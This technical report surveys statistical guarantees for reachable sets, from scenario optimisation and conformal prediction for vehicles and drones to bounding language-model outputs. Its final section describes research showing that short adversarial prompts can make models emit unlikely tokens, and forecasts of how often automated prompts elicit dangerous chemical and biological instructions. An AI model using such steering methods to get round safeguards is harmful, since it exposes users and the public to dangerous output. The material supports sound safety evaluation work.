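Ten runs are too few to fit a good set, and even a perfect result on ten test runs proves very little. The last row comes from a method that uses every run both to fit the set and to derive ε. It took 22 minutes for the oscillator and 5.5 hours for the quadcopter, while holdout testing took less than a minute for either.

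### Scenario optimisation

*Scenario optimisation* uses the same sample to fit a set and to bound its violation probability. Suppose the analyst draws K end states in six dimensions and takes the smallest box that contains them. The box has a lower and an upper limit for each coordinate, so the analyst fits m = 12 numbers. Normally at most 12 of the samples touch a side, and removing any other sample would leave the box unchanged.

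A new sample falls outside the box around the first K samples only if it is one of the 12 or fewer samples that determine the box around all K + 1. Since the samples are independent and come from one distribution, each is equally likely to be the newest. The average violation probability is therefore at most 12/(K + 1). *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos, 2025) gives the general form of this result.

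That is an average over all samples the analyst might have drawn. To get a guarantee with confidence 1 − β, it is enough to draw

K ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + m)

samples. For the six-dimensional box with ε = 0.01 and β = one in a million, this is 200 × (13.8 + 12), or about 5,164. The formula is simple but generous, and the binomial condition behind it requires only about 3,600. A holdout test of an existing box would reach the same ε and β with 1,375 runs, if none of them ended outside.

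These formulas require the fit to be a convex optimisation problem, roughly one in which a solver can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. For more flexible shapes, the analyst can instead count the samples that determine the fitted set, usually by removing each sample in turn and refitting. The refitting is what took 5.5 hours for the quadcopter.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* starts from a set that already exists and adjusts its size. The analyst draws K fresh samples and gives each a score, such as how much the set would have to grow or shrink to just reach it. The new size is the score in position

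⌈(K + 1)(1 − α)⌉

from the smallest, where α is the chosen error rate and the brackets mean rounding up. A further sample is equally likely to take any rank among the K + 1 scores, so it falls outside the resized set with probability at most α.

With K = 999 and α = 0.01, the analyst uses the 990th score and leaves nine samples outside. The 1% is again an average, this time over possible calibration samples. About one calibration in twenty produces a resized set with a violation probability above roughly 1.6%. An analyst who wants 95% confidence that the probability is at most 1% must use the 995th score, which leaves four samples outside.

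### How the methods compare

Dietrich and colleagues (2026) compare scenario optimisation with conformal prediction and work out when they agree. If the shape of the set is fixed, scenario optimisation only has to fit its size. The analyst can discard the k samples with the highest scores and accept a larger ε in return. The fitted size is then the smallest that covers the remaining samples, which is one of the sorted scores. Conformal prediction also picks one of the sorted scores, so the two methods produce the same set whenever they leave out the same number of samples.

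In a test with a 5% error rate, β = 10⁻⁹ and 72,347 samples, scenario optimisation and conformal prediction produced almost identical sets. With 1,047 samples, the sets differed because scenario optimisation discarded six samples and conformal prediction, in its usual form, discarded about 51. The 5% bound had to hold with near certainty for scenario optimisation, but only on average for conformal prediction.

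Holdout testing gives a tighter limit than conformal prediction once the analyst has counted violations. Conformal prediction requires the analyst to fix α before seeing the samples. If the analyst instead sets α to match the k violations counted, α depends on chance and the proof no longer applies. A valid version must hold for every possible count from 0 to K at once, so it can allot only β/(K + 1) to each. Holdout testing doesn't need to divide β this way, because the set stays fixed and the formula already allows for a random count. In trials on the oscillator, the average limit with 1,500 samples was 0.0226 for holdout testing and 0.0280 for conformal prediction. With 15,000 samples, the limits were 0.0073 and 0.0084.

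The comparison corrects an earlier error of this kind. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023) used the counted violations to set α. Its argument from conformal prediction is therefore mistaken, but its formula is the same as the one for holdout testing, so it remains valid for a set chosen before the samples were drawn.

Dietrich and colleagues recommend holdout testing for a tight limit with few assumptions, and scenario optimisation for fitting a set and obtaining its guarantee together. Conformal prediction can improve a poor initial set, but if the analyst wants a PAC guarantee, scenario optimisation over the set's size alone makes an equivalent adjustment with fewer samples.

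### Checking a learned reachable set

DeepReach, which Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin published in 2021, trains a neural network to approximate the value V in Hamilton–Jacobi reachability instead of computing it on a grid. V determines the safe states and a safe controller. Because the network can be wrong, some of the states it classes as safe may lead to a collision.

Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, check the learned set by simulation. They sample states that the network classifies as safe and run the learned controller from each. If any run fails, they raise the threshold for "safe" to the highest learned value among the failed states, then draw a completely new sample. They stop when no run in a sample fails, typically within three or four rounds. They fit only the threshold, so m = 1, and each round needs 75,683 states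 for ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻¹⁶.

In one test, three vehicles with nine state variables in total had to avoid each other. The check removed 26% of the learned safe set. The remaining set still contained unsafe states. About five of a million new states drawn from it led to a collision, far fewer than the 1,000 that the guarantee would allow.

A few bad states can make this method discard a large region. The 2023 method instead counts the failures and allows a larger ε. For the same three vehicles, lowering the guaranteed safe share from 99.999% to 99.974% increased the volume of the set from 0.56 to 0.81 of the state space. This also made the limit on failures 26 times higher, so whether the trade is a good one depends on the use.

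In *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*, Feng, Qiu and Bansal (2025) improved the network's training by giving it approximate solutions from simulated runs. They then applied the same kind of check, again with ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻¹⁶. The table shows how much of the state space passed.

| System | State variables | DeepReach alone | With the new training |
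|---|---|---|---|
| Drone moving vertically | 2, plus a fixed parameter | 0% | 24.6% |
| Model race car | 7 | 0% | 76.1% |
| Quadcopter | 13 | 71.3% | 93.7% |
| Publisher–subscriber system | 40 | 38.2% | 97.1% |

For the vertical drone, a grid computation puts the true safe share at 26.2%, so the check missed little of it. No such comparison exists for the larger systems. The number of samples needed for a given ε and β doesn't depend on the number of state variables, because the check adjusts only one threshold. This is why the check can handle 40 variables.

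The horizons in these tests were only 1 to 1.2 seconds. A longer trial used the learned set to correct an unsafe controller for the race car. The car completed 30 runs of 25 seconds without a collision, whereas the uncorrected controller crashed every time. By the holdout formula, however, 30 clean runs only limit the crash probability to at most 9.5% with 95% confidence.

### What the guarantee assumes

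All of these guarantees depend on conditions that the sample itself cannot establish.

- The samples must be independent, and the analyst must not use the test runs to choose the set they test. Trying many candidate sets is allowed if the analyst divides β among them. This costs little, because the number of samples grows only with the logarithm of 1/β. Concentrating samples where the network is probably wrong breaks independence and needs a different proof. Deglurkar, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Active Calibration of Reachable Sets Using Approximate Pick-to-Learn*, provide one for a simulated drone race with 12 state variables. With 90% confidence, it limited the rate of misclassified states to about 10% when two variables could vary and 21% when four could. Even there, the researchers reused one calibration sample throughout, on the grounds that the resulting dependence is weak.
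- The system must meet the same distribution in use as in the sample. Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026), in *From Global to Local*, check a learned controller for a similar race with 158 samples, which gives ε = 0.1 and β = 0.001. They note that these limits apply to the states they sample, not to the states the drone meets while racing. A controller steers the system towards some states and away from others, so the two distributions generally differ.
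- The simulator must be faithful to the real system. The checks of learned sets described above all use simulated runs, and the models that Feng and colleagues used contain no disturbances. Test runs on the real machine would remove this assumption, but few machines can be run 75,683 times, especially from states that may end in a crash.
- The users must be able to tolerate the failure rate. With ε = 0.0003, up to 300 of every million runs may leave the estimated set. Leaving it isn't always an accident, since the states just outside may be safe, but the guarantee gives no information about where those runs end. More samples reduce ε but never bring it to 0. Dietrich and colleagues show that replacing the probability with certainty requires extra knowledge of how the system behaves, and a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

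## How does a sampled guarantee weaken with dimension, time and an adversary?

If the set in a safety guarantee is an estimate R̂ fitted to sampled runs, the proof that property P holds throughout the set is as sound as before, but the claim that the system stays in it becomes a probability. P can fail only when the state is outside R̂, so

Pr(P fails) ≤ V(R̂) ≤ ε

where V(R̂) is the violation probability and the second inequality holds with confidence 1 − β. The guarantee now limits how often P fails but no longer excludes failure.

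The risk adds up with use. The chance of at least one excursion from R̂ in n uses can be as high as

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

If 10,000 test runs produce no excursion, holdout testing gives 95% confidence that ε, the chance of an excursion per run, is at most 0.0003. At that ε, 10,000 clean runs would have had a probability of only 5%, so the chance of at least one excursion in the next 10,000 runs could be as high as 95%. An operator who uses the system as often as the testers ran it therefore can't rule out an excursion from those tests alone, though the true chance may be far lower.

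Longer runs also weaken the guarantee if an analyst bounds each state variable at each step separately, because the chances of error add up. Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2024), in *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*, note that with n variables and K steps, each bound can have an error probability of only ε/(nK) if the overall probability is to stay within ε. For six variables, 100 steps and an ε of 1%, that is one in 60,000. Conformal prediction then needs at least 59,999 calibration runs, compared with 99 for a single bound with a 1% chance of error. Hashemi and colleagues avoid this by bounding a single quantity, each run's largest weighted error over all variables and steps.

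Even then, the guarantee stops at the end of the horizon. An invariant set would cover unlimited time, but a finite sample can't establish one.

### Small probability, large region

The system x' = x/2 + w from the first section shows how much a small ε can hide. It starts at 0, and this time w is uniform between −0.2 and 0.2. The largest possible state after five steps is 0.3875. If dᵢ = 0.2 − wᵢ is the amount by which the i-th disturbance falls short of its maximum, the final state falls short by

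d₅ + d₄/2 + d₃/4 + d₂/8 + d₁/16

For this sum to be at most 0.02, all five disturbances have to cooperate. The probability is

(0.02⁵ × 2¹⁰ / 5!) / 0.4⁵ = 1/375,000

Ten thousand random runs have about a 97% chance of all missing this region, but an adversary who picks w = 0.2 at every step always reaches it.

The largest end state in 10,000 random runs is typically about 0.35, so an interval fitted to those runs extends from about −0.35 to 0.35. This interval leaves out about a tenth of the reachable set's length, although on average only one new run in 5,000 ends outside it. If the unsafe set starts at 0.36, the interval contains no unsafe state and the limit on the violation probability is correct, but the adversary still reaches the unsafe set every time.

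The *Hausdorff distance* measures this kind of error. For two sets A and B it is

d_H(A, B) = max( largest distance from a point of A to B, largest distance from a point of B to A )

In the example, this distance is about 0.04. A limit on the distance is much more useful for safety than a limit on ε. If the estimate is within r of the reachable set, an analyst can widen the estimate by r in every direction to get an enclosure. A proof over the widened set covers every reachable state, including those that only an adversary would find. The one remaining risk is that the sample was unrepresentative and the distance is larger than r.

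### When a small ε implies a small distance

Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, work out when a limit on probability also limits the distance. They consider a system with n state variables that starts somewhere in an initial set and then follows a fixed rule for a time T, with no further disturbances. They impose three conditions:

- The initial set is thick everywhere. Each of its points lies in a ball of radius r₀ that fits inside the set, which rules out spikes and sharp corners.
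- The distance between two runs grows by a factor of at most e^(LT), where L is a constant of the system called the *Lipschitz constant*.
- Sampling neglects no part of the initial set. Its density is at least a fraction ρ of the uniform density everywhere.

Let R be the radius of a ball with the same volume as the initial set. A small ball of radius s around any initial state contains a ball of radius s/2 that lies inside the set, so a random start lands near that state with probability at least ρ(s/2R)ⁿ. Any run that starts within re^(−LT) of the state also ends within r of where that state's run ends. Every neighbourhood of radius r in the reachable set therefore has a probability of at least

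q(r) = ρ (r / (2R e^(LT)))ⁿ

If some reachable state were more than r from the estimate, the estimate would also miss every state within r of that state, and the violation probability would be at least q(r). So if ε is smaller than q(r), every reachable state is within r of the estimate.

Because of the exponent n, the number of clean runs needed rises steeply with the number of state variables. For a ball-shaped initial set, uniform sampling and a system that doesn't spread runs apart, ε = 0.0003 limits the gap to 3.5% of R with two state variables, but only to 52% of R with six. Getting back to 3.5% with six would require ε = 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹, which takes about 110 billion clean runs instead of 10,000. Checks like the one in the previous section, which handled 40 variables with 75,683 samples, avoid this growth because they limit only probability. They provide very little information about how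 far the missed states may be from the estimate.

The density condition matters in practice. Liu and colleagues sampled a disk in three ways, one with uniform density and two with density that faded to zero at the edge at different rates. They ran the same simple system from each sample. After a million runs, one standard estimator had an average error of 0.007 with uniform sampling and 0.06 or 0.18 with the other two, depending on how fast the density faded.

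The one-dimensional example has a similar problem. States near 0.3875 are rare because five independent disturbances must all be close to their maximum. Liu and colleagues leave out systems with freely chosen inputs, partly because important regions may then have very little probability. Their theorems therefore don't apply to the disturbed systems in most of this report, which may well be harder to sample.

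### How many samples an accurate set needs

Under the three conditions, the endpoints of N independent runs come within r of every reachable state with probability at least 1 − δ if

N ≥ (4ⁿ e^(nLT) Rⁿ / (ρrⁿ)) × [ ln(8ⁿ e^(nLT) Rⁿ / rⁿ) + ln(1/δ) ]

To prove this, Liu and colleagues cover the reachable set with balls of radius r/2 and calculate how many runs it takes until every ball probably contains an endpoint. Once every ball does, any reachable state is within r of an endpoint, because both are within r/2 of the centre of the same ball.

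They also prove that a cleverer way of fitting the set can't avoid the exponential growth. For sufficiently small r, any method needs at least

N ≥ (e^(nLT) Rⁿ / (2ⁿ⁺¹ rⁿ)) × ln(1/(2δ))

independent endpoints. With fewer, there is always some system in the class for which the error exceeds r with a probability greater than δ. The proof uses two initial sets, each a ball with a small hole in a different place. The system spreads both out by the factor e^(LT), until the holes are big enough to matter. A run can tell the two cases apart only if it starts where one of the sets has its hole, and with too few runs this probably never happens.

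The following table gives both bounds for R/r = 10, δ = 0.05 and uniform sampling.

| State variables | LT | Samples any method needs | Samples proven to be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 213 | 163,000 |
| 2 | 2 | 1,570 | 1.4 million |
| 6 | 1 | 7.3 million | 5.8 × 10¹³ |
| 6 | 2 | 2.9 billion | 2.8 × 10¹⁶ |
| 12 | 1 | 4.6 × 10¹³ | 1.8 × 10²⁶ |

Each extra variable multiplies the minimum by e^(LT)R/(2r), which is about 14 when LT = 1. Doubling the horizon from LT = 1 to LT = 2 multiplies the minimum by about 7 with two variables and about 400 with six.

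The two bounds grow in the same way with accuracy and horizon, but for six variables they differ by a factor of about eight million, so an engineer can't use the theorems to decide how many runs to plan. The theorems do show that a few thousand random runs can't guarantee an accurate set for every six-variable system of this kind.

A particular system can need far fewer samples than the worst case. *Fundamental Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (Liu, Tabbara and colleagues, October 2026) extends the same team's analysis to systems whose runs move closer together over time. One test used a two-variable system that spirals inwards from a square set of starting states. Reaching an accuracy of 0.03 in 95% of trials took about 30,000 samples at time 0 but only about 100 by time 2.75, because the reachable set had shrunk.

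The extension also allows sets with corners. At the corner of a box in n dimensions, only 1/2ⁿ of a small surrounding ball lies inside the box, so random starts rarely land near the corner. For sets with corners that sharp, the minimum rises by a factor of 2ⁿ, from 7.3 million to 464 million with six variables and LT = 1.

Both lower bounds apply only to methods that use nothing but the endpoints of independent runs. A method that also uses the initial set and the equations can do far better, as the invariant interval in the one-dimensional example shows. The bounds also don't cover methods in which each new run depends on the results of earlier ones.

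### Choosing the runs adversarially

Thomas Lew and Marco Pavone developed *adversarial sampling*, a method of this second kind, for reachability. It begins with random runs and computes the centre and spread of their endpoints. It then shifts each starting state in the direction that should move its endpoint further from the centre, keeps it within the initial set, and runs the system again. It adds the new endpoints to the old ones and can repeat the process.

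In their first paper, Liu and colleagues tried this on simulated robot arms with two, three and four links. Each link adds two state variables, an angle and a speed. A weak controller steered the arm for one second, and they took the smallest convex set containing the endpoints as their estimate. The budget of up to 3,000 runs included the shifted ones. The error fell roughly as a power of the number of runs, and the fitted powers imply the following.

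| State variables | Increase in runs needed to halve the error, random | Same, adversarial | Reduction in error from adversarial sampling at 3,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12-fold | 7-fold | 39% |
| 6 | 27-fold | 13-fold | 36% |
| 8 | 65-fold | 23-fold | 31% |

The researchers conclude that adversarial sampling improves the constants but not the scaling. The table supports a slightly weaker claim. Adversarial sampling reduced the error at a faster rate at each size, but performance still deteriorated with dimension. Halving the error took about three times as large an increase with eight variables as with four.

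The October experiment used a simplified form of adversarial sampling and a box with intact corners. At 3,000 runs, adversarial sampling improved on random sampling by 59% with four variables, 21% with six and 13% with eight. With 2 to 100 runs, it was 1% to 17% worse, because half of the runs used slightly altered copies of the same states.

This is limited evidence about adaptive methods in general, because it covers only one kind of machine at three sizes. The researchers also measured the October errors against 2,000 other simulated endpoints, which may miss the extremes. A better search might do much better, and the lower bound need not apply to it. The time horizon mattered less than in the worst case. In the first study the error grew only slowly with time, which the researchers attribute to the controller keeping the runs close to each other.

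### When conditions differ from the sample

If the distribution in use differs from the one in testing by a known amount, an analyst can recover part of the guarantee.

One measure of change is the *total variation distance* τ, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If runs leave the set with probability at most ε in the simulator, they leave it with probability at most ε + τ in the real world. Hashemi and colleagues use this bound to set the target for the simulator. To guarantee a real-world probability of at most 1% when τ is 0.4%, the analyst has to achieve slightly less than 0.6% in the simulator. If τ is 1% or more, the analyst cannot guarantee 1%, however many runs they simulate.

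Another correction reweights the calibration samples to resemble the new distribution. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) notes that this requires knowing the likelihood ratios, which measure how much more or less common each case has become.

*Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees* (Pantazis and Chong, 2026) deals with both distribution shifts and tampering. The method takes N independent sampled trajectories, assumes an adversary can move each one by a distance of at most a, and fits a ball, ellipsoid or zonotope for each time step. The fit may leave some trajectories partly outside, at a penalty the analyst chooses.

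The analyst next counts the trajectories that can touch or leave the fitted sets after the worst allowed tampering. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (Campi, Carè and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that uses this count, the chosen confidence and N to calculate a limit ε_A on the probability that a new trajectory could leave the sets, even if the adversary tampers with it.

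The same limit helps with shifted distributions. The *Wasserstein distance* μ is the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the probability in one distribution to turn it into the other. For a shift of at most μ, the chance that a new trajectory leaves the sets is at most

ε_A + μ/a

This holds because each trajectory from the new distribution can be paired with one from the old so that the average distance within pairs is μ. At most a fraction μ/a of the pairs can be more than a distance a apart, since otherwise the average would exceed μ. In the remaining pairs, the adversary could have made the new trajectory from the old one, so ε_A already covers it.

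The analyst needs to know a and μ in advance, and the original sample contains no information about a future adversary or shift. Pantazis and Chong themselves changed the distributions in their simulations, so they could calculate that μ was at most 0.0243. Trajectories left the sets at a rate below the theoretical limit for all three shapes. An engineer deploying a real system would have to estimate μ from operating experience, and if the estimate is too low, the limit no longer holds.

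The allowance a must also be 100 times the shift μ to keep the added term μ/a to one percentage point. But a larger allowance lets more trajectories leave the sets, which raises ε_A unless the analyst enlarges the sets. In one example, Campi and colleagues draw the smallest convex shape around 500 random points in a disk of radius 1 and allow for a shift of μ = 0.001. Of the 30 values of a they tried, the best was 0.023, which gave an upper limit of 21% on the chance that a new point falls outside the shape. A shift of this size can move the outermost 6% of the probability onto the rim of the disk, outside the shape.

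A modestly wider bound sometimes gives a much stronger guarantee. Campi and colleagues used flight data from a small remotely piloted NASA aircraft that its operators had deliberately stalled. They fitted a band to 1,350 measurements to predict the aircraft's lift, and represented differences between flights as tampering. When they fitted the band to the plain data, 108 measurements could touch or leave it after tampering, which gave a limit of 12%. A second band, fitted to displaced copies of each measurement as well, was 18% wider, but the count fell to 14 and the limit to 2.9%. Rough estimates from four further flights were 7.6% and 1.4%, both below their limits. But the allowance covered only the differences that flights typically show, so it has the same weakness as any disturbance limit based on measurements.

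In all of these results, chance picks the trajectory first and the adversary then alters it slightly. In the one-dimensional example, an allowance of 0.02 would widen the sampled interval to about ±0.37, but an adversary who chose all five disturbances could still reach 0.3875. To cover that adversary, the allowance would have to let any sampled end state move to any other reachable one, a distance of up to 0.775. That is the full width of the reachable set, and an analyst who knew it would already have the bound that the sampling was meant to supply.

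## Can the behaviour of a language model or agent be bounded?

Users of a public chatbot write its prompts, so a language model can routinely face an adversary who chooses every input. Its state, a text of up to thousands of tokens, is also much larger than a vehicle's. Existing enclosures of complete transformers cover only a small neighbourhood of one input and a single prediction step. Researchers have therefore studied which outputs are possible at all and how rare the bad ones are.

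### Text as a state

The definitions from the first section can be adapted to language models. The state is the text so far, and the prompt is the control input. The model picks a next token and appends it to the text, which gives the next state. The output is any measured property of the text, such as its last word, its length or whether a classifier labels it harmful. The reachable set contains every output that some allowed prompt can produce.

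Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023), in *Taming AI Bots*, gave an early version of this account. Their state is the last C tokens, where C is the longest text the model can take in. With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens and C = 1,000, there are 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ possible states. They distinguish the set R of all texts the model can generate from a smaller set,

R_θ = { x ∈ R : P(x) ≥ θ }

which contains only the texts that the model generates with probability at least θ.

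The probability matters because models usually draw the next token at random, and softmax gives every token in the vocabulary a probability above 0. Every text within the length limit, including every harmful one, is therefore reachable from every prompt. Asking whether a text is reachable is only useful if the model always picks its most likely token, or if one ignores outputs below some probability.

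Soatto and colleagues call a model *controllable* if, for every meaningful text (one built from pieces of text found on the internet), some starting text makes the model almost certain to produce it. For a chatbot that takes turns with a user, they prove a necessary condition and a sufficient condition for controllability. The necessary condition is that, whatever the latest tokens are, some choice of the earlier ones can make any given token come next. The sufficient condition is much stronger, because the user must be able to do this by changing a single token, and each choice of that token must produce a different next token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, all 50,000 choices would have to produce different next tokens in every context. Real models almost certainly fail this condition, since many small changes to a text leave the most likely next word the same. The conclusion that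 chatbots are controllable therefore rests on a postulate about well-trained models that the theorems don't establish.

### What a short prompt can do

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, measured reachability on real models: Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b. They fixed a passage x₀ from Wikipedia and chose a target token y. A search algorithm then looked for a prompt of at most k tokens that, placed before the passage, would make y the model's most likely next token. A model is *k–ε controllable* on a collection of such pairs if

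Pr( y ∉ R_k(x₀) ) ≤ ε

where R_k(x₀) is the set of tokens that prompts of length k or less can produce.

With prompts of up to ten tokens, the word that actually came next in the article was reachable in at least 97% of 5,000 cases. The 75 tokens that a model initially ranked highest were reachable at least 85% of the time. When the researchers drew targets evenly from the whole ranking, the search succeeded for 46% of them on Falcon-7b. When it succeeded, tokens from the bottom of the ranking needed prompts about as long as those for tokens from the top. Some of the least likely tokens became the most likely with a prompt of four tokens or fewer.

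These percentages are lower limits, because a search can fail even when a suitable prompt exists. The results for low-ranked tokens are the most relevant to safety, because they suggest that an output's low probability after ordinary text is weak evidence that an adversary can't make the model produce it.

Bhargava and colleagues also prove a limit from the other side, for a single attention layer. The layer's output is a weighted average, partly of values from the fixed passage and partly of values from the prompt. Let r be the part of the passage's own contribution that points at right angles to the desired output. The prompt has to cancel r, and each of its k tokens can contribute only a limited amount γ, so the desired output is unreachable if

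r > kγ

This gives an enclosure of the layer's possible outputs, but not of a complete model's. The value the formula gives for γ also grows exponentially with the size of some of the layer's weights, so the enclosure may be too loose to exclude much in practice.

### Can some input produce any output?

A function is *surjective* if every point in its output space comes from at least one input. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, ask which network designs have this property *almost always*, meaning for all settings of the weights except a set with zero volume. They don't need to know how a network was trained, since training is very unlikely to end on an exceptional setting.

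Their main theorem concerns a pattern that most modern transformers use in every layer:

g(x) = x + f(LN(x))

Here f is any continuous function, such as attention, and LN is *layer normalisation*, which rescales its input to a standard size. The size of f(LN(x)) therefore can't exceed some limit M, however large x is.

The argument is simplest when x is a single number. If g(x) is x plus a term between −M and M, then g(x) is below any chosen target when x is sufficiently negative and above it when x is sufficiently positive. Since g is continuous, it must equal the target somewhere in between.

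With more dimensions, the proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which says that a continuous map from a ball into itself leaves at least one point where it was. For a target y, the researchers need an x that satisfies

x = y − f(LN(x))

The right-hand side has length at most M plus the length of y. It therefore maps a slightly larger ball into itself, and its fixed point is the required input. A stack of surjective layers is also surjective, so a whole transformer of this kind can produce any sequence of output vectors.

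The result depends on the design. Linear attention, a simplified form of attention, is almost always surjective, but attention without the added x and two-layer ReLU networks are not.

The theorem assumes that an attacker can feed the network arbitrary vectors. Someone typing a prompt can only choose from a fixed table with one vector per token, and a chatbot also feeds its own output back in as it writes. Jiang and Haghtalab therefore acknowledge that their theorems don't directly apply to attacks through prompts. They also prove only that a suitable input exists, and finding it may take too much computation.

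The result was demonstrated on GPT-2, a model released years before 2025. With suitable input vectors, its last layer produced a 37-word sentence from a 2025 *New York Times* article. The sentence can't have been in the training data, so producing a text doesn't prove that a model has learned it.

The danger is limited because an attacker who steers a model to a particular text this way must already know the text, much as if they had asked the model to repeat it. Jiang and Haghtalab consider the risk more serious for robots, because an attacker may know exactly which movement would cause damage. They prove that for almost any sequence of actions, some sequence of observations makes a common type of robot controller produce it. But the theorem allows the observations to take arbitrarily large values, whereas a camera only delivers pixel values within a fixed range. The result applies more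 directly to image generators that turn random noise into a picture by fixed steps, if the attacker can choose the noise.

For these designs, the theorem rules out a guarantee that no input vector leads to a harmful output. A guarantee may still be possible for a restricted set of inputs, such as all prompts up to a certain length.

### Estimating reachable outputs from sampled prompts

Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, estimate the reachable outputs of a model by sampling, without looking inside it. They divide the possible outputs into N categories, draw m prompts from a distribution that the analyst chooses, and record which categories occur. With probability at least 1 − δ, the record includes every category that has a probability of at least p, provided that

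m ≥ max( N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p) )

The second term applies the reasoning behind holdout testing to all the categories at once. The chance of missing at least one category with probability p or more is at most N(1 − p)ᵐ, and setting this equal to δ gives the formula.

For two categories such as "safe" and "unsafe", with δ = 0.05 and p = 0.01, the formula requires 368 samples. For p = one in a million, it requires about 3.7 million. These are PAC guarantees like those for vehicles, and they have the same weakness. If a category never appears in the samples, Cheng and colleagues call it unreachable with probability at least 1 − δ. That claim is too strong, because the theorem shows only that the category is rarer than p under the chosen distribution of prompts.

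An adversary's prompt can be far rarer than any practical p. There are about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, so a uniform sample would almost never include a particular one. Yet Bhargava and colleagues found that prompts of that length were enough to produce many of the unlikely tokens in their experiments.

*GenCtrl* also estimates which outputs a user can obtain from nearly every starting point. The method draws k starting texts, estimates the reachable set for each and keeps only the categories that all of them share. To find the categories that are reachable from at least a share 1 − α of starting texts, the analyst needs

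k ≥ log(ε δ_C) / log(1 − α)

where ε limits the error and δ_C is the chance that the starting texts are unrepresentative. With α = 0.1 and both of the others at 0.05, k is 57.

Users can use this set to check whether they can reliably get what they ask for. A safety analysis needs to include unsafe outputs that only a few starting texts lead to, but the true set for α = 0.1 would omit even an output reachable from 80% of starting texts.

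In the main experiment, the researchers asked three language models with three to four billion parameters to write stories at a requested level of formality, from 0 to 1. A separate network scored each story, and the model received feedback over five turns. Without examples in the prompt, none of the models covered the full range. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered it by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B did not. Even these two often overshot the requested level after feedback.

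Larger versions of Qwen covered more of the range, but the 14-billion-parameter version still missed the requested level by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random scores. On another task, Gemma3-4B was almost perfect at producing an even or odd number on request. When image generators were asked for between 0 and 20 objects on a white background, even the best had a median error of about 3.5 objects.

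Cheng and colleagues state that the guarantees hold only for the chosen prompts, starting texts and scoring method. The guarantees also require many samples when outputs have many independent features. Six features with ten levels each give a million categories, for which the formula requires at least a million samples. The researchers suggest using coarser categories, such as safe and unsafe.

### Outputs too rare to sample

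Some outputs are too rare to find by sampling but still matter, because even a tiny probability adds up over the many prompts that a popular model answers.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested four ways to estimate the probability of a rare output without waiting for one to occur. The task was to estimate how often a given token would be the top choice of a transformer with one, two or four layers when it was run on random inputs. There were eight kinds of input, such as hexadecimal characters or English words in random order. Wu and Hilton first ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs to find the true frequencies, then picked tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could use only 65,536 runs, too few for random sampling to be of much use.

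Two of the methods use importance sampling. If p is the original distribution of inputs and q is one that makes the event more common, the estimate is the average of

(p(x) / q(x)) × [1 if the model outputs the token, otherwise 0]

over inputs x drawn from q. If a certain input is 1,000 times as likely under q as under p, it counts for only a thousandth.

The other two methods extrapolate from the model's internal values and don't need to observe the event. The better one splits the vector that enters the model's final step into two parts and treats them as independent. It combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 real samples yield about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The simpler method fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

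Both importance-sampling methods were more accurate than either form of extrapolation. Extrapolating with a normal distribution was barely better than giving the same optimal guess for every token. But importance sampling must find inputs that cause the event, so it can fail wherever a search for adversarial inputs would fail. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input with a particular hash is infeasible, but the probability of getting that hash is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random.

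It is too early to rely on these estimates for real models. The researchers corrected each method's raw output with a formula fitted to the known probabilities of other tokens, and nobody would have such probabilities for a truly rare failure. The rarest tokens each appear only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so their "true" probabilities are also rough. The tokens in each input were independent of one another, and the behaviour tested was a single token, whereas harmful behaviour usually takes many.

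*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) addresses the same problem by splitting a rare event into more common stages. For example, a one-in-a-billion event could consist of nine stages, each with a one-in-ten chance once the previous stage has occurred. It also proposes a new scoring rule, because an underestimate can hide a real failure while an overestimate wastes auditors' time.

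### Forecasting failures at scale

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from a small set of test prompts to a large deployment. They measure each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that one random answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A prompt that the model refuses 999 times out of 1,000 has an elicitation probability of 0.001, though it would look safe in most single trials.

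Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. The forecast assumes that, for large n,

−log Q(n) = c / nˢ

and estimates the constants c and s from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test set. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a probability of one in a million and the worst in 1,000 has one in 10,000. The exponent then falls from 6 to 4, or by a third, for a tenfold increase in prompts. The forecast for the worst prompt in 100,000 is an exponent of about 1.8, or a probability of 1.7%.

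The researchers tested this on two Claude models and their base versions, using automatically generated requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for a simpler statistical model. If the 72% and 1.7 figures cover the same forecasts, the ones that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler model.

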